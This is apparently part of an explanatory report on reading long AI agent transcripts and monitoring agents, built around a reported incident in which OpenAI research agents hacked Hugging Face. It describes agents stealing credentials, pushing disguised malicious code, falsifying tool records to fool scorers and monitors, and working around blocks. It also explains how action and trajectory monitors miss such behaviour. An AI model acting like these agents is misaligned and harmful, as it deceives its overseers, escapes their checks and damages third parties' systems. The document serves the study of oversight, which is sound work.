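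Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly routine. He points out that its report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning. Wijk and colleagues do quote the agents, but OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim passages and removed some details to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from omissions they mark, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that question comes only from OpenAI.

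### What changed with the production harness

OpenAI argues that its customers face a much lower risk, because the agents in July ran without the usual safeguards. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold with the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products.

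This is a far larger effect than *ImpossibleBench* found on its longer coding tasks, where strict instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating only modestly. The two sets of experiments differ in the models, the tasks and the kind of violation. OpenAI also changed the harness and the instructions together, so its result does not show which caused the effect. OpenAI calls its own experiments preliminary, and it credits the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another.

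OpenAI does not give the rate before or after the change, and a 100-fold reduction can still leave many cases. Suppose 5% of runs without the production harness compromised outside systems. In 20,000 runs, that would be 1,000 cases, and a 100-fold reduction would leave ten. Ten cases might be manageable if the agents worked separately, but in July a single agent found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others followed.

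## Reading the logs of long runs

Most of what outsiders know about the attack on Hugging Face comes from the agents' own transcripts, which are far too long to read in full. At 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, a transcript of 5 million tokens takes

5,000,000 × 0.75 / 250 = 15,000 minutes

or 250 hours, which is more than six working weeks. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts, and many of them ran to several million tokens. If the average was 5 million, one person would need about 160 years of full-time work to read them all.

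This is only a rough guide, because much of a transcript is code and program output. A skilled reader can skim most of that, but the parts that matter take longer to understand than ordinary prose.

### Why a record of failures is hard to follow

Suppose a 5-million-token run contains 300 attempts, one of which breaks a rule. Each attempt takes about 50 minutes to read, so someone who starts at the beginning will need 125 hours on average to reach the violation. They can't safely skip the failed attempts, because the one that breaks the rule may be among them.

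The important step can also look trivial. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main message board in July, began by making a few test entries on the package server to see what it would allow, as programmers routinely do.

Other entries make sense only to someone who has read much of what came before. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the agents' messages, and Wijk and colleagues at first took it for a stage in a joint project. They didn't learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit to OpenAI, when they had more complete transcripts. They still don't know what some phrases in the messages mean.

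The end of a transcript may not help much. Agents often leave discarded attempts out of their final reports, as the InnovationEval results showed. Many of the agents in the July attack stopped before they could finish, and some of their transcripts break off early. Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at which cheats the agents finally submitted.

Even the order of events was uncertain, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for places where an agent had happened to see the time, and spaced the steps in between evenly. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a poor measure of the method's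 accuracy over long stretches without any.

### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their understanding changed each time they received more data.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too little evidence for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Signs that most of the attack's activity was missing |
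| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete set, in which falsified records came to light |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later estimated that they covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

To check the new set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for who wrote each one. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and probably identified the writer of six more. If the tracing was correct, up to 4.7% of messages could still have come from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence. Resets of the agents' computers had also erased parts of some transcripts, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

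They also had the 1.2 million entries from the board itself. Most were fragments of about 6,000 files that agents had split to fit the board's length limit, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages.

### How AI agents did the reading

The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The agents searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. In each search, the model read every transcript one context window at a time, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions.

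Searching every transcript matters most when the behaviour is rare. On their first visit, the investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for some questions. If a behaviour occurs in 7% of transcripts, a sample of 30 has an 89% chance of including at least one case. If it occurs in only one transcript in 1,300, as with the agent that refused to join the attack, the chance is 2%.

OpenAI provided the computing for the work free. At its list prices, this would have cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. By the last visit, the investigators could process up to 400 million tokens a minute, which a person would need 20,000 hours to read.

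The analysing agents replaced an impossible amount of text with well over a thousand pages of their own reports, which was still too much for three people in six days. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages take 33 hours to read, not counting time to check them against the transcripts. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures. They found the reports hard to understand, and the most important findings often did not stand out.

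### What the analysing agents got wrong

Some errors were simple. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to search freely for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up.

Other results depended heavily on how the investigators framed the question. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. The number of messages was also uncertain. A second method counted about 110,000, probably because it included messages that agents tried and failed to post.

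The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change and the repository's owner might have too.

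The second opinion made the account less accurate. Copies of one model may share the same bias, so it is risky to rely on their agreement. The agent's justifications may be part of the cause, since a reader has to take in a great deal of its reasoning to follow a run.

A worse possibility is that the analysing agents misled the investigators on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues worried that reading about agents working together might make it more inclined to join in. They noticed no lies but are not confident they would have caught one. One of the investigators wrote on X, in a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage.

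Giving the agents better instructions helped somewhat. The investigators could also have compared the results with those of another company's model, which would be less likely to share Sol's biases but might still make its own mistakes.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. In practice, the alternative to a flawed machine reading is therefore a human reading of a very small sample. The machine reading is more useful for finding cases, as long as people check the important ones themselves. Its percentages and summaries of motives are less trustworthy.

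### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool records that the agents had falsified. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", returned immediately. The agent's reasoning shows that this was a successful test of faking a tool record.

By the end of 9 July, at least 30 agents had altered a recorded output. Within two more days, agents could appear to run one command while running another. They planned to use this to try to fool the scorer.

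The true number is probably higher. An earlier sweep for deception missed the falsified records altogether, and the later sweep for tampering missed at least one known case, by PHASEONE10841. Wijk and colleagues think the model had trouble following the falsification because much of it happened in background processes.

Two separate searches can help estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one search finds 80 cases, another finds 60, and 48 appear in both. The second search found 48 of the first one's 80 cases, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all cases, the total is 60/0.6 = 100. The two searches together found 92, so an estimated 8 were missed. This works only if the searches miss cases independently. If both miss the subtle cases, as two searches by the same model may well do, the estimate will be too low.

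The agents had to prepare each falsification with actions that appear in the transcript, and they could see only output that the transcript contains. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry, and the agents showed little interest in altering their recorded reasoning. Someone who reads the whole transcript therefore has a chance of spotting the preparation, while a monitor that looks only at a later command and its output has much less evidence.

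A tool record is only as reliable as the computer that produces it. If an agent controls that computer, investigators need a second record from somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the logs of the company under attack. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the July attack.

The copy of the message board is not fully independent evidence, because agents had gained control of the system that hosted the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, because the agents had little reason to and their known attempts to delete messages failed. The researchers could not check this because they had no transcripts from the final days.

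### OpenAI's account of the same logs

OpenAI also reports that agents tried to erase or falsify their records. But it says that none of the attempts to manipulate tool records that it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

The two statements conflict if OpenAI's graders and monitors read those same transcripts, but not if they use a separate record that the agents did not affect. OpenAI may also mean only that nobody tampered with the log, since the logging system stored the false output as it received it from the tool, although a monitor would still have read that false output.

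OpenAI does not say which record it means. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Until OpenAI specifies the record, its statement is not good evidence that monitors saw what the agents actually did.

### Access and independence

Critics of the inquiry argue that OpenAI gave the investigators too little access for the result to count as independent. OpenAI set the dates and limited the work to seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

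This last restriction makes causes especially hard to study, because finding out what the agents would have done under other conditions would require new runs of the model. Transcripts can show only what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account. The investigators say they marked every important omission, but critics reply that a company that can remove information and refuse access next time influences what outsiders write, even if it never openly removes anything.

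Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls they made while drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free computing. They also describe OpenAI as forthcoming and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

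Their account of the three visits supports both sides. OpenAI let them return twice and gave them much better data, though it did not have to. But if the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, it would have missed the falsified records and most of the attack's activity.

METR has since asked for more than it received. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

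### What logs reveal that scores hide

Researchers also search logs when nothing has obviously gone wrong. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. Using a language model to help search the logs, they found agents that looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and agents that misused credit cards in a flight-booking exercise. A score alone doesn't show whether an agent worked out an answer or looked it up.

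The logs from that study contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. An average run would take nearly six hours to read, though perhaps less because agents' logs often repeat earlier text. The models are now old, but even fairly short runs like these are too long to read in large numbers.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. The user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether an agent took a shortcut, and a model looks for relevant passages. AISI's Inspect Scout also lets researchers search large collections of transcripts, either with a model or by simple text matching. In AISI's study of hacking exercises, a model found the cheating by reading the transcripts, which shows that this kind of search can add information to a score.

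OpenAI has done the largest search of this kind. After the attack, it reviewed the reasoning, actions and answers from millions of past runs. These included the run in which an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate, and the training score had counted the copy as a success.

However, researchers have to know roughly what they are looking for. The general sweep for deception missed the falsified tool records in the July transcripts. The investigators came across some of them during later analysis and then designed a sweep for tampering. A search may therefore find nothing only because it was not designed to look for the right behavior.

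### Monitors and long transcripts

A monitor that reads a run as it happens has the same difficulties as an investigator but has less time. *ImpossibleBench* offers some evidence that longer runs are harder to monitor, because its monitors caught a much smaller share of the cheats on SWE-bench tasks than on short programming problems.

The difference can't all be due to length, because the SWE-bench code is also more complicated and agents can give more plausible excuses for changing it. A cleaner test would place the same forbidden action in transcripts of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens, surrounded by ordinary work, and measure how often a monitor finds it. It should also vary the distance between the action and the instruction that forbids it. A monitor might easily find a suspicious command in a long log but miss an edit that was wrong only because of an instruction the user gave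 at the start.

Splitting a transcript into pieces keeps each piece short enough for a model to read carefully, but it can separate an action from the instruction that applies to it. The software can add the original instructions to every piece, but choosing which of the agent's earlier actions to include is harder.

Another solution is to summarise the logs, but each level of summary can lose important details. Wijk and colleagues often had one agent manage a large tree of others, which passed their findings upwards. Suppose each level has a 90% chance of keeping an important detail. After three levels, the chance that the detail reaches a person is 0.9³, or 73%. The model writing the first summary may leave out an action it classifies as harmless, and is more likely to do so if it is biased towards the agent.

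More encouragingly, OpenAI's current monitors gave an early alarm in a replay of the July attack. But OpenAI already understood that incident, and it says it used hindsight to get better at finding this type of behaviour in its reviews of past runs. If the monitors in the replay had the same advantage, the result probably overstates how well they would do with an unfamiliar kind of incident.

### How much the reasoning reveals

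The agents' written reasoning was the investigators' best evidence of motive. It showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task and exposed many of the falsified records. OpenAI likewise describes the models as very explicit about their attempts to deceive the grader.

Models do not always write down this much. In AISI's hacking exercises, the models' reasoning often gave no sign of their cheating.

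A clean chain of thought should therefore reassure a reader only so far. Suppose that 10% of an agent's runs involve cheating and that honest runs never look suspicious. If the reasoning reveals 60% of the cheating, as it might for GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance that a run with clean reasoning involved cheating is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

In those exercises, Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning could have revealed at most 13%. If the reasoning reveals only that much, the chance is nearly 9%, only slightly lower than before anyone read it.

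The agents in the July attack may therefore have been unusually candid, or they may only seem so because investigators find deception more easily when an agent writes about it. The cases investigators know of are probably more explicit than the ones they missed. The finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from people is some evidence that they had no such aim, but it would be stronger evidence if researchers knew how often these models act on an aim without writing it down.

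Even when a log includes the agent's reasoning, it can also be hard to understand. The July agents wrote in fragments, with task numbers and private terms such as "poisoned", which described an agent that had seen its answer by improper means. Wijk and colleagues had to mark parts of their paraphrases as uncertain. The text was still recognisably English, and they could usually follow it with enough context, but finding that context often took a long time.

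The agents may have been candid because they didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues aren't sure where this belief came from. They suggest it may be connected with OpenAI's policy of trying not to train models on their chains of thought, which would mean the models never learned to consider how a scorer would judge them.

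OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning in all work where a model has access to tools. More monitoring does not necessarily make this reasoning less candid, because a model's habits change through training. The risk is greater if developers train a model to avoid reasoning that a monitor flags, because the model could learn to omit the incriminating reasoning and still take the action.

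## Supervising large numbers of agent actions in everyday use

Investigators can spend days on the logs of one incident, but a company that uses agents every day has to check far more activity, often before the next action runs. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month, about one every 80 seconds for each agent, and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total.

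### What everyday use looks like

Most people use agents for much smaller jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with its models from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the median turn, from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 45 minutes in January 2026, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn. These figures predate models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic presents as suitable for hours of unattended work.

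Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but they may also have set harder tasks that needed more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical details or corrections, so the interruption rate is weak evidence of how well people notice dangerous actions.

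Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% seemed to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high. Involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic could not link these actions into complete runs, so a violation spread over several harmless-looking steps would not show up in its figures.

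### Twice the code, with less human review

Software developers have long checked each other's work through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague can review before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to use AI to double its pull requests per engineer. The company nearly reached that target after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

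| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the total tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. People's capacity for careful review hardly changed, so most of the extra pull requests got a quick approval or an automatic review.

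The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not suddenly fall. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. It could also miss the violations that matter in long runs. If the billing agent edits a test to make it pass, nobody has a reason to reverse the change until the date function fails for a customer.

The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a more mixed picture, based on public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8 points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between contributors. Among people who operated whole fleets of agents,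 the rate was below 30%. The same kind of contributor had a rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

AI companies expected this shortage of reviewers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argued that there would quickly be more code than people could review thoroughly, and proposed automatic review as one safeguard among several. But a code reviewer sees only the finished change. An agent can do damage earlier in the run, so companies also need to check its actions.

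### Asking a person to approve each action

The simplest check is a prompt that asks the user to allow or refuse each action. At ten seconds per prompt, reviewing a million actions would take about 2,800 hours, or nearly three hours each if a thousand users shared the work equally.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone does not prove carelessness, because an attentive person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that approval works worst on long runs.

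Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model decides whether an action may run, and the model blocked 89% of them. The people caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If people had caught 13.6% of commands regardless of which ones they saw, as might be expected from inattention, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The lower number suggests that people had trouble with the same commands as the model, although a difference of ten cases is small.

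The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Developers might read more carefully if a command could delete their own customers' data. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks could explain part of that gap.

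Many people also avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. By contrast, when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that people read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another design.

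### Checking a sample

A company can reduce the work by having people check a random sample. Suppose that 10 of a million daily actions are harmful and staff check 1% of all actions. At one minute each, the 10,000 checks take 167 hours, and the chance of finding at least one harmful action that day is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

After 30 days, the chance rises to 95%. Sampling can therefore reveal that a problem exists, but usually too late to prevent a particular case.

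Sampling works much better for common behaviour. If agents ignore an instruction in 5% of runs, a sample of 100 runs will almost certainly include a few examples and will give a rough estimate of the rate. Reviewers should sample whole runs so that they also see the user's instructions.

Staff can also check an automatic monitor by reading a random sample of the actions it didn't flag. If they read only flagged actions, they will find the monitor's false alarms but not its misses. The sample can reveal some misses, but finding very rare ones requires a huge sample. If staff find no harmful actions in 3,000 unflagged ones, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million unflagged actions a day, that would mean a thousand harmful ones.

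### A model that reviews each action

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by risk before a model reviews them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and tends to block uncertain cases. If it flags an action, the second reads the same text and reasons about it before deciding. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let more of the dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the miss rate rose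 from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. The model-written analyses of the July attack support this choice, because the models tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Hiding the results also protects the classifier from malicious instructions on web pages, but it means the classifier cannot check whether a detail, such as the number of a job to cancel, came from a reliable source.

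In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work does not clearly permit an agent to overwrite its history. Auto mode works best on actions that are dangerous regardless of what the user said. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which auto mode had a miss rate of 81% on 128 ambiguous cases. Some of these cases never reached the classifier because they were ordinary file edits.

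The billing agent's forbidden edit could go unchecked for the same reason. The test file is inside the project, so auto mode would allow the edit without sending it to the classifier. The user could undo the edit later, but would have to look at the changes to find it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent reviews an action only when it would cross the boundary of the sandbox. The reviewer approves about 99% of these requests, and sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. These figures measure how much work the reviewer saves people, but not how many of the approved requests are harmful.

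Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's best published result. Anthropic itself recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to working systems.

### A monitor that follows the whole run

Some violations are spread across several actions and are easier to see in the whole run than in any single step. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a temporary folder, compresses the folder an hour later, and then sends it to an outside service that the user had approved for error reports. A reviewer who looks at each step alone may approve all three without noticing that the agent is sending customer data to a company that should not have it.

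Action-level review overlaps with trajectory-level monitoring, since auto mode's classifier also has access to the agent's earlier actions. But the classifier uses them to evaluate the next action, while a trajectory-level monitor evaluates where the whole run is heading. Users can resume a session if OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model pauses it by mistake. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less. Without published error rates, the monitor's accuracy cannot be reliably compared with auto mode's.

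Anthropic also has a second system that reviews complete transcripts after the fact. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automatic review, and about 50 reach a person. If each took only five minutes to read, people would need more than 8,000 hours to read all 100,000 and about four hours to read the 50. But if staff can read at most 50 a week and there are 80 serious cases, at least 30 will go unread even if the system ranks them perfectly.

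Companies test monitors of this kind by putting artificial attacks into transcripts and counting how many the monitor flags. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticizes Anthropic for reporting this number but not how many of the attacks reach a human reviewer, since later filters can discard flagged attacks. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks and the later filters pass on a tenth of those, reviewers see only 9% of all the attacks.

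Even an excellent monitor will also miss incidents in transcripts it never reads. Anthropic's agents searched about 141,000 transcripts for hacking tests in which Claude had entered real outside systems, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts. Anthropic's two-stage sweep covered 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

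### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful actions, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones

Checking the 1,009 alarms at five minutes each takes 84 hours, more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The people checking may also become less attentive, as Anthropic's testers did after many harmless prompts.

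One person can review 96 alarms a day, so the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for that person to handle them all. Setting the monitor to flag less would do this, but it would probably miss more harmful actions. Alternatively, a second model can review the alarms first. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, people receive about 58 alarms and spend less than five hours on them, but they see 8 of the 10 harmful actions instead of 9. They could see even fewer if both models tend to misjudge the same cases.

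Risk tiers reduce the number of actions the monitor has to check. Suppose that 1% of all actions are high-risk, such as deleting data or contacting outsiders, and that these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If the same monitor checks only this group, it produces about 7 true alarms and 10 false ones, which together take an hour and a half to review. It misses the other two harmful actions, however obvious, because whoever defined the tiers classed those kinds of action as low-risk.

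The disruption from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the block. Auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 wrongly blocked actions in a million, four times as many as in the example. But auto mode usually returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for another way to continue, so most errors lead to a retry and take no human time. This makes a cautious monitor much easier to run, but people don't see most of the blocks, including the correct ones.

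### The cost of rereading a run

Trajectory-level monitoring has another cost. If a run has n steps of s tokens each, and the monitor rereads everything after every step, it reads

s(1 + 2 + … + n) = s · n(n + 1)/2

tokens. For 1,000 steps of 1,000 tokens, this comes to about 500 million, compared with 1 million for a single pass. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the monitor would cost $500 per run. A million actions a day would make up 1,000 such runs and cost about half a million dollars a day.

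| How the monitor reads the run | Tokens read | What it can miss or catch too late |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 million | Everything it finds has already happened |
| All of it, after every step | 500 million | Steps whose meaning becomes clear only later |
| All of it, after every 50 steps | 10.5 million | Harm done in the 49 steps between checks |
| Latest step plus a 5,000-token summary | 6 million | Details that the summary leaves out |

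Periodic checks save the most effort on slow, reversible work. Fifty edits to a program do little damage if the user can undo them all, but one command can delete a database. A sensible compromise is to review the agent's actions every 50 steps and before any high-risk action, though the second check works only if the software recognises the action as high-risk.

Summaries save even more, but they can hide an important action even if the software keeps the user's instructions in full. In the customer-data example, a summary might record only that the agent "prepared files for an error report".

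Leaving out the agent's explanations and tool results also reduces the amount of text to read. If the user's messages and the agent's actions make up a tenth of the text, even rereading the whole shortened record after each step takes 50 million tokens instead of 500 million. Anthropic found that its classifier also did better on real cases with this shorter record. That improvement may not carry over to a trajectory-level monitor, which might need the tool results to detect, for example, that the files contained customer records.

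### Limits on attempts and permissions

Developers can also give monitors less to watch, for example by limiting how often an agent may keep trying. Claude Code's auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if nobody is there to ask.

The number matters because an agent that makes more attempts is more likely to get a harmful action past the monitor. If the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each harmful action, independently of the others, an agent that makes three harmful attempts has a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting at least one past it. With 20 attempts, the chance is 98%. Real attempts are not independent, and a classifier that correctly refuses an action will probably refuse close variations of it too. But an agent can learn from each refusal, as OpenAI's model did when it changed its code after a security scanner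 blocked it. A low limit therefore helps more against a persistent agent than you would expect from the monitor's detection rate.

The limit can also stop harmless runs. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong will be blocked 20 times after about 5,000 actions on average. A short coding session won't come near this, but a run of several days might. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if errors were independent, so the limit on consecutive blocks interferes much less with long runs.

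Neither limit counts ordinary failures. If the billing agent makes 300 permitted changes and the tests still fail, auto mode would not stop it, although so many failures suggest that something may be wrong with the task. A separate limit on failed attempts would bring in the user. It would have to count attempts that repeat an earlier idea as well as new ones, because the software cannot easily tell them apart.

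Permission boundaries can make some checks unnecessary. An agent without access to customer records cannot send them to anyone, however long it tries. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that replacing the human reviewer with a model gives the agent no new network or folder access. But Anthropic's engineers point out that developers must reconfigure a sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks which need the network weaken its isolation. Sandboxes can also have flaws, and a persistent agent has more time to find them, as OpenAI's speedrun case showed.

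Tight permissions can also make a task impossible, as when the billing agent could not download the package. A restriction is safer if the agent knows about it from the start and has a way to request an exception.

At a checkpoint, a person reviews the work at a natural break, such as after the plan or before the agent publishes a result. People seem to be good at this kind of review, since users reject plans far more often than single commands. Three checkpoints in each of 1,000 daily runs, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours a day. That is too much for a central safety team, but it is only 15 minutes per run for the people who asked for the work and know what they wanted. A checkpoint can still fail if the person sees only the agent's summary, because the agent may have left out the step that mattered.

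### What agents should do after a refusal

OpenAI's training to help its model remember instructions on long runs should reduce violations caused by forgetting. It will do less to stop agents from knowingly breaking rules, as many agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. For those cases, developers also need to tell agents what to do when they meet an obstacle.

Anthropic and OpenAI have written similar rules into their coding products. After Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it tells Claude to respect the boundary in good faith and find a safer path, not a way around the block. OpenAI's Auto-review tells the agent to find a "materially safer path or stop and ask the user". OpenAI's wording makes stopping an explicit choice, and "materially" rules out a small change that leaves the risk the same.

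Both rules leave the agent to decide what counts as safer, and a persistent agent may judge this badly. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. This would have worked around the failed upload but leaked the report. Auto mode blocked it and asked the user what to do. In another case from Anthropic's records, an agent could not log in to a service and started looking for other credentials. The obstacle was an ordinary error, so no refusal had prompted the agent to stop and ask. A rule that covers only blocked actions would apply too late in such cases.

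Determining what the user has authorised is also difficult. OpenAI describes a reviewer for its staff's agents that can approve high-risk actions if the user has given sufficient authorisation. The most common mistake Anthropic's classifier made was misjudging whether authorisation was sufficient. Users could make this judgement easier by naming the exact action they permit, but they would have to foresee what the agent will need.

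Agents sometimes stop on their own. In Anthropic's study of everyday use, Claude asked for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 12% of its stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval, which are the right responses to two common obstacles. However, the study counts only the times Claude stopped. To measure how reliably it stops, researchers would also need to count the times it met the same obstacles and continued without asking.

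If agents are required to report failure, their harness also has to accept such reports. For example, giving GPT-5 the option to declare a task impossible sharply reduced its cheating.

### The objection that stopping early loses solutions

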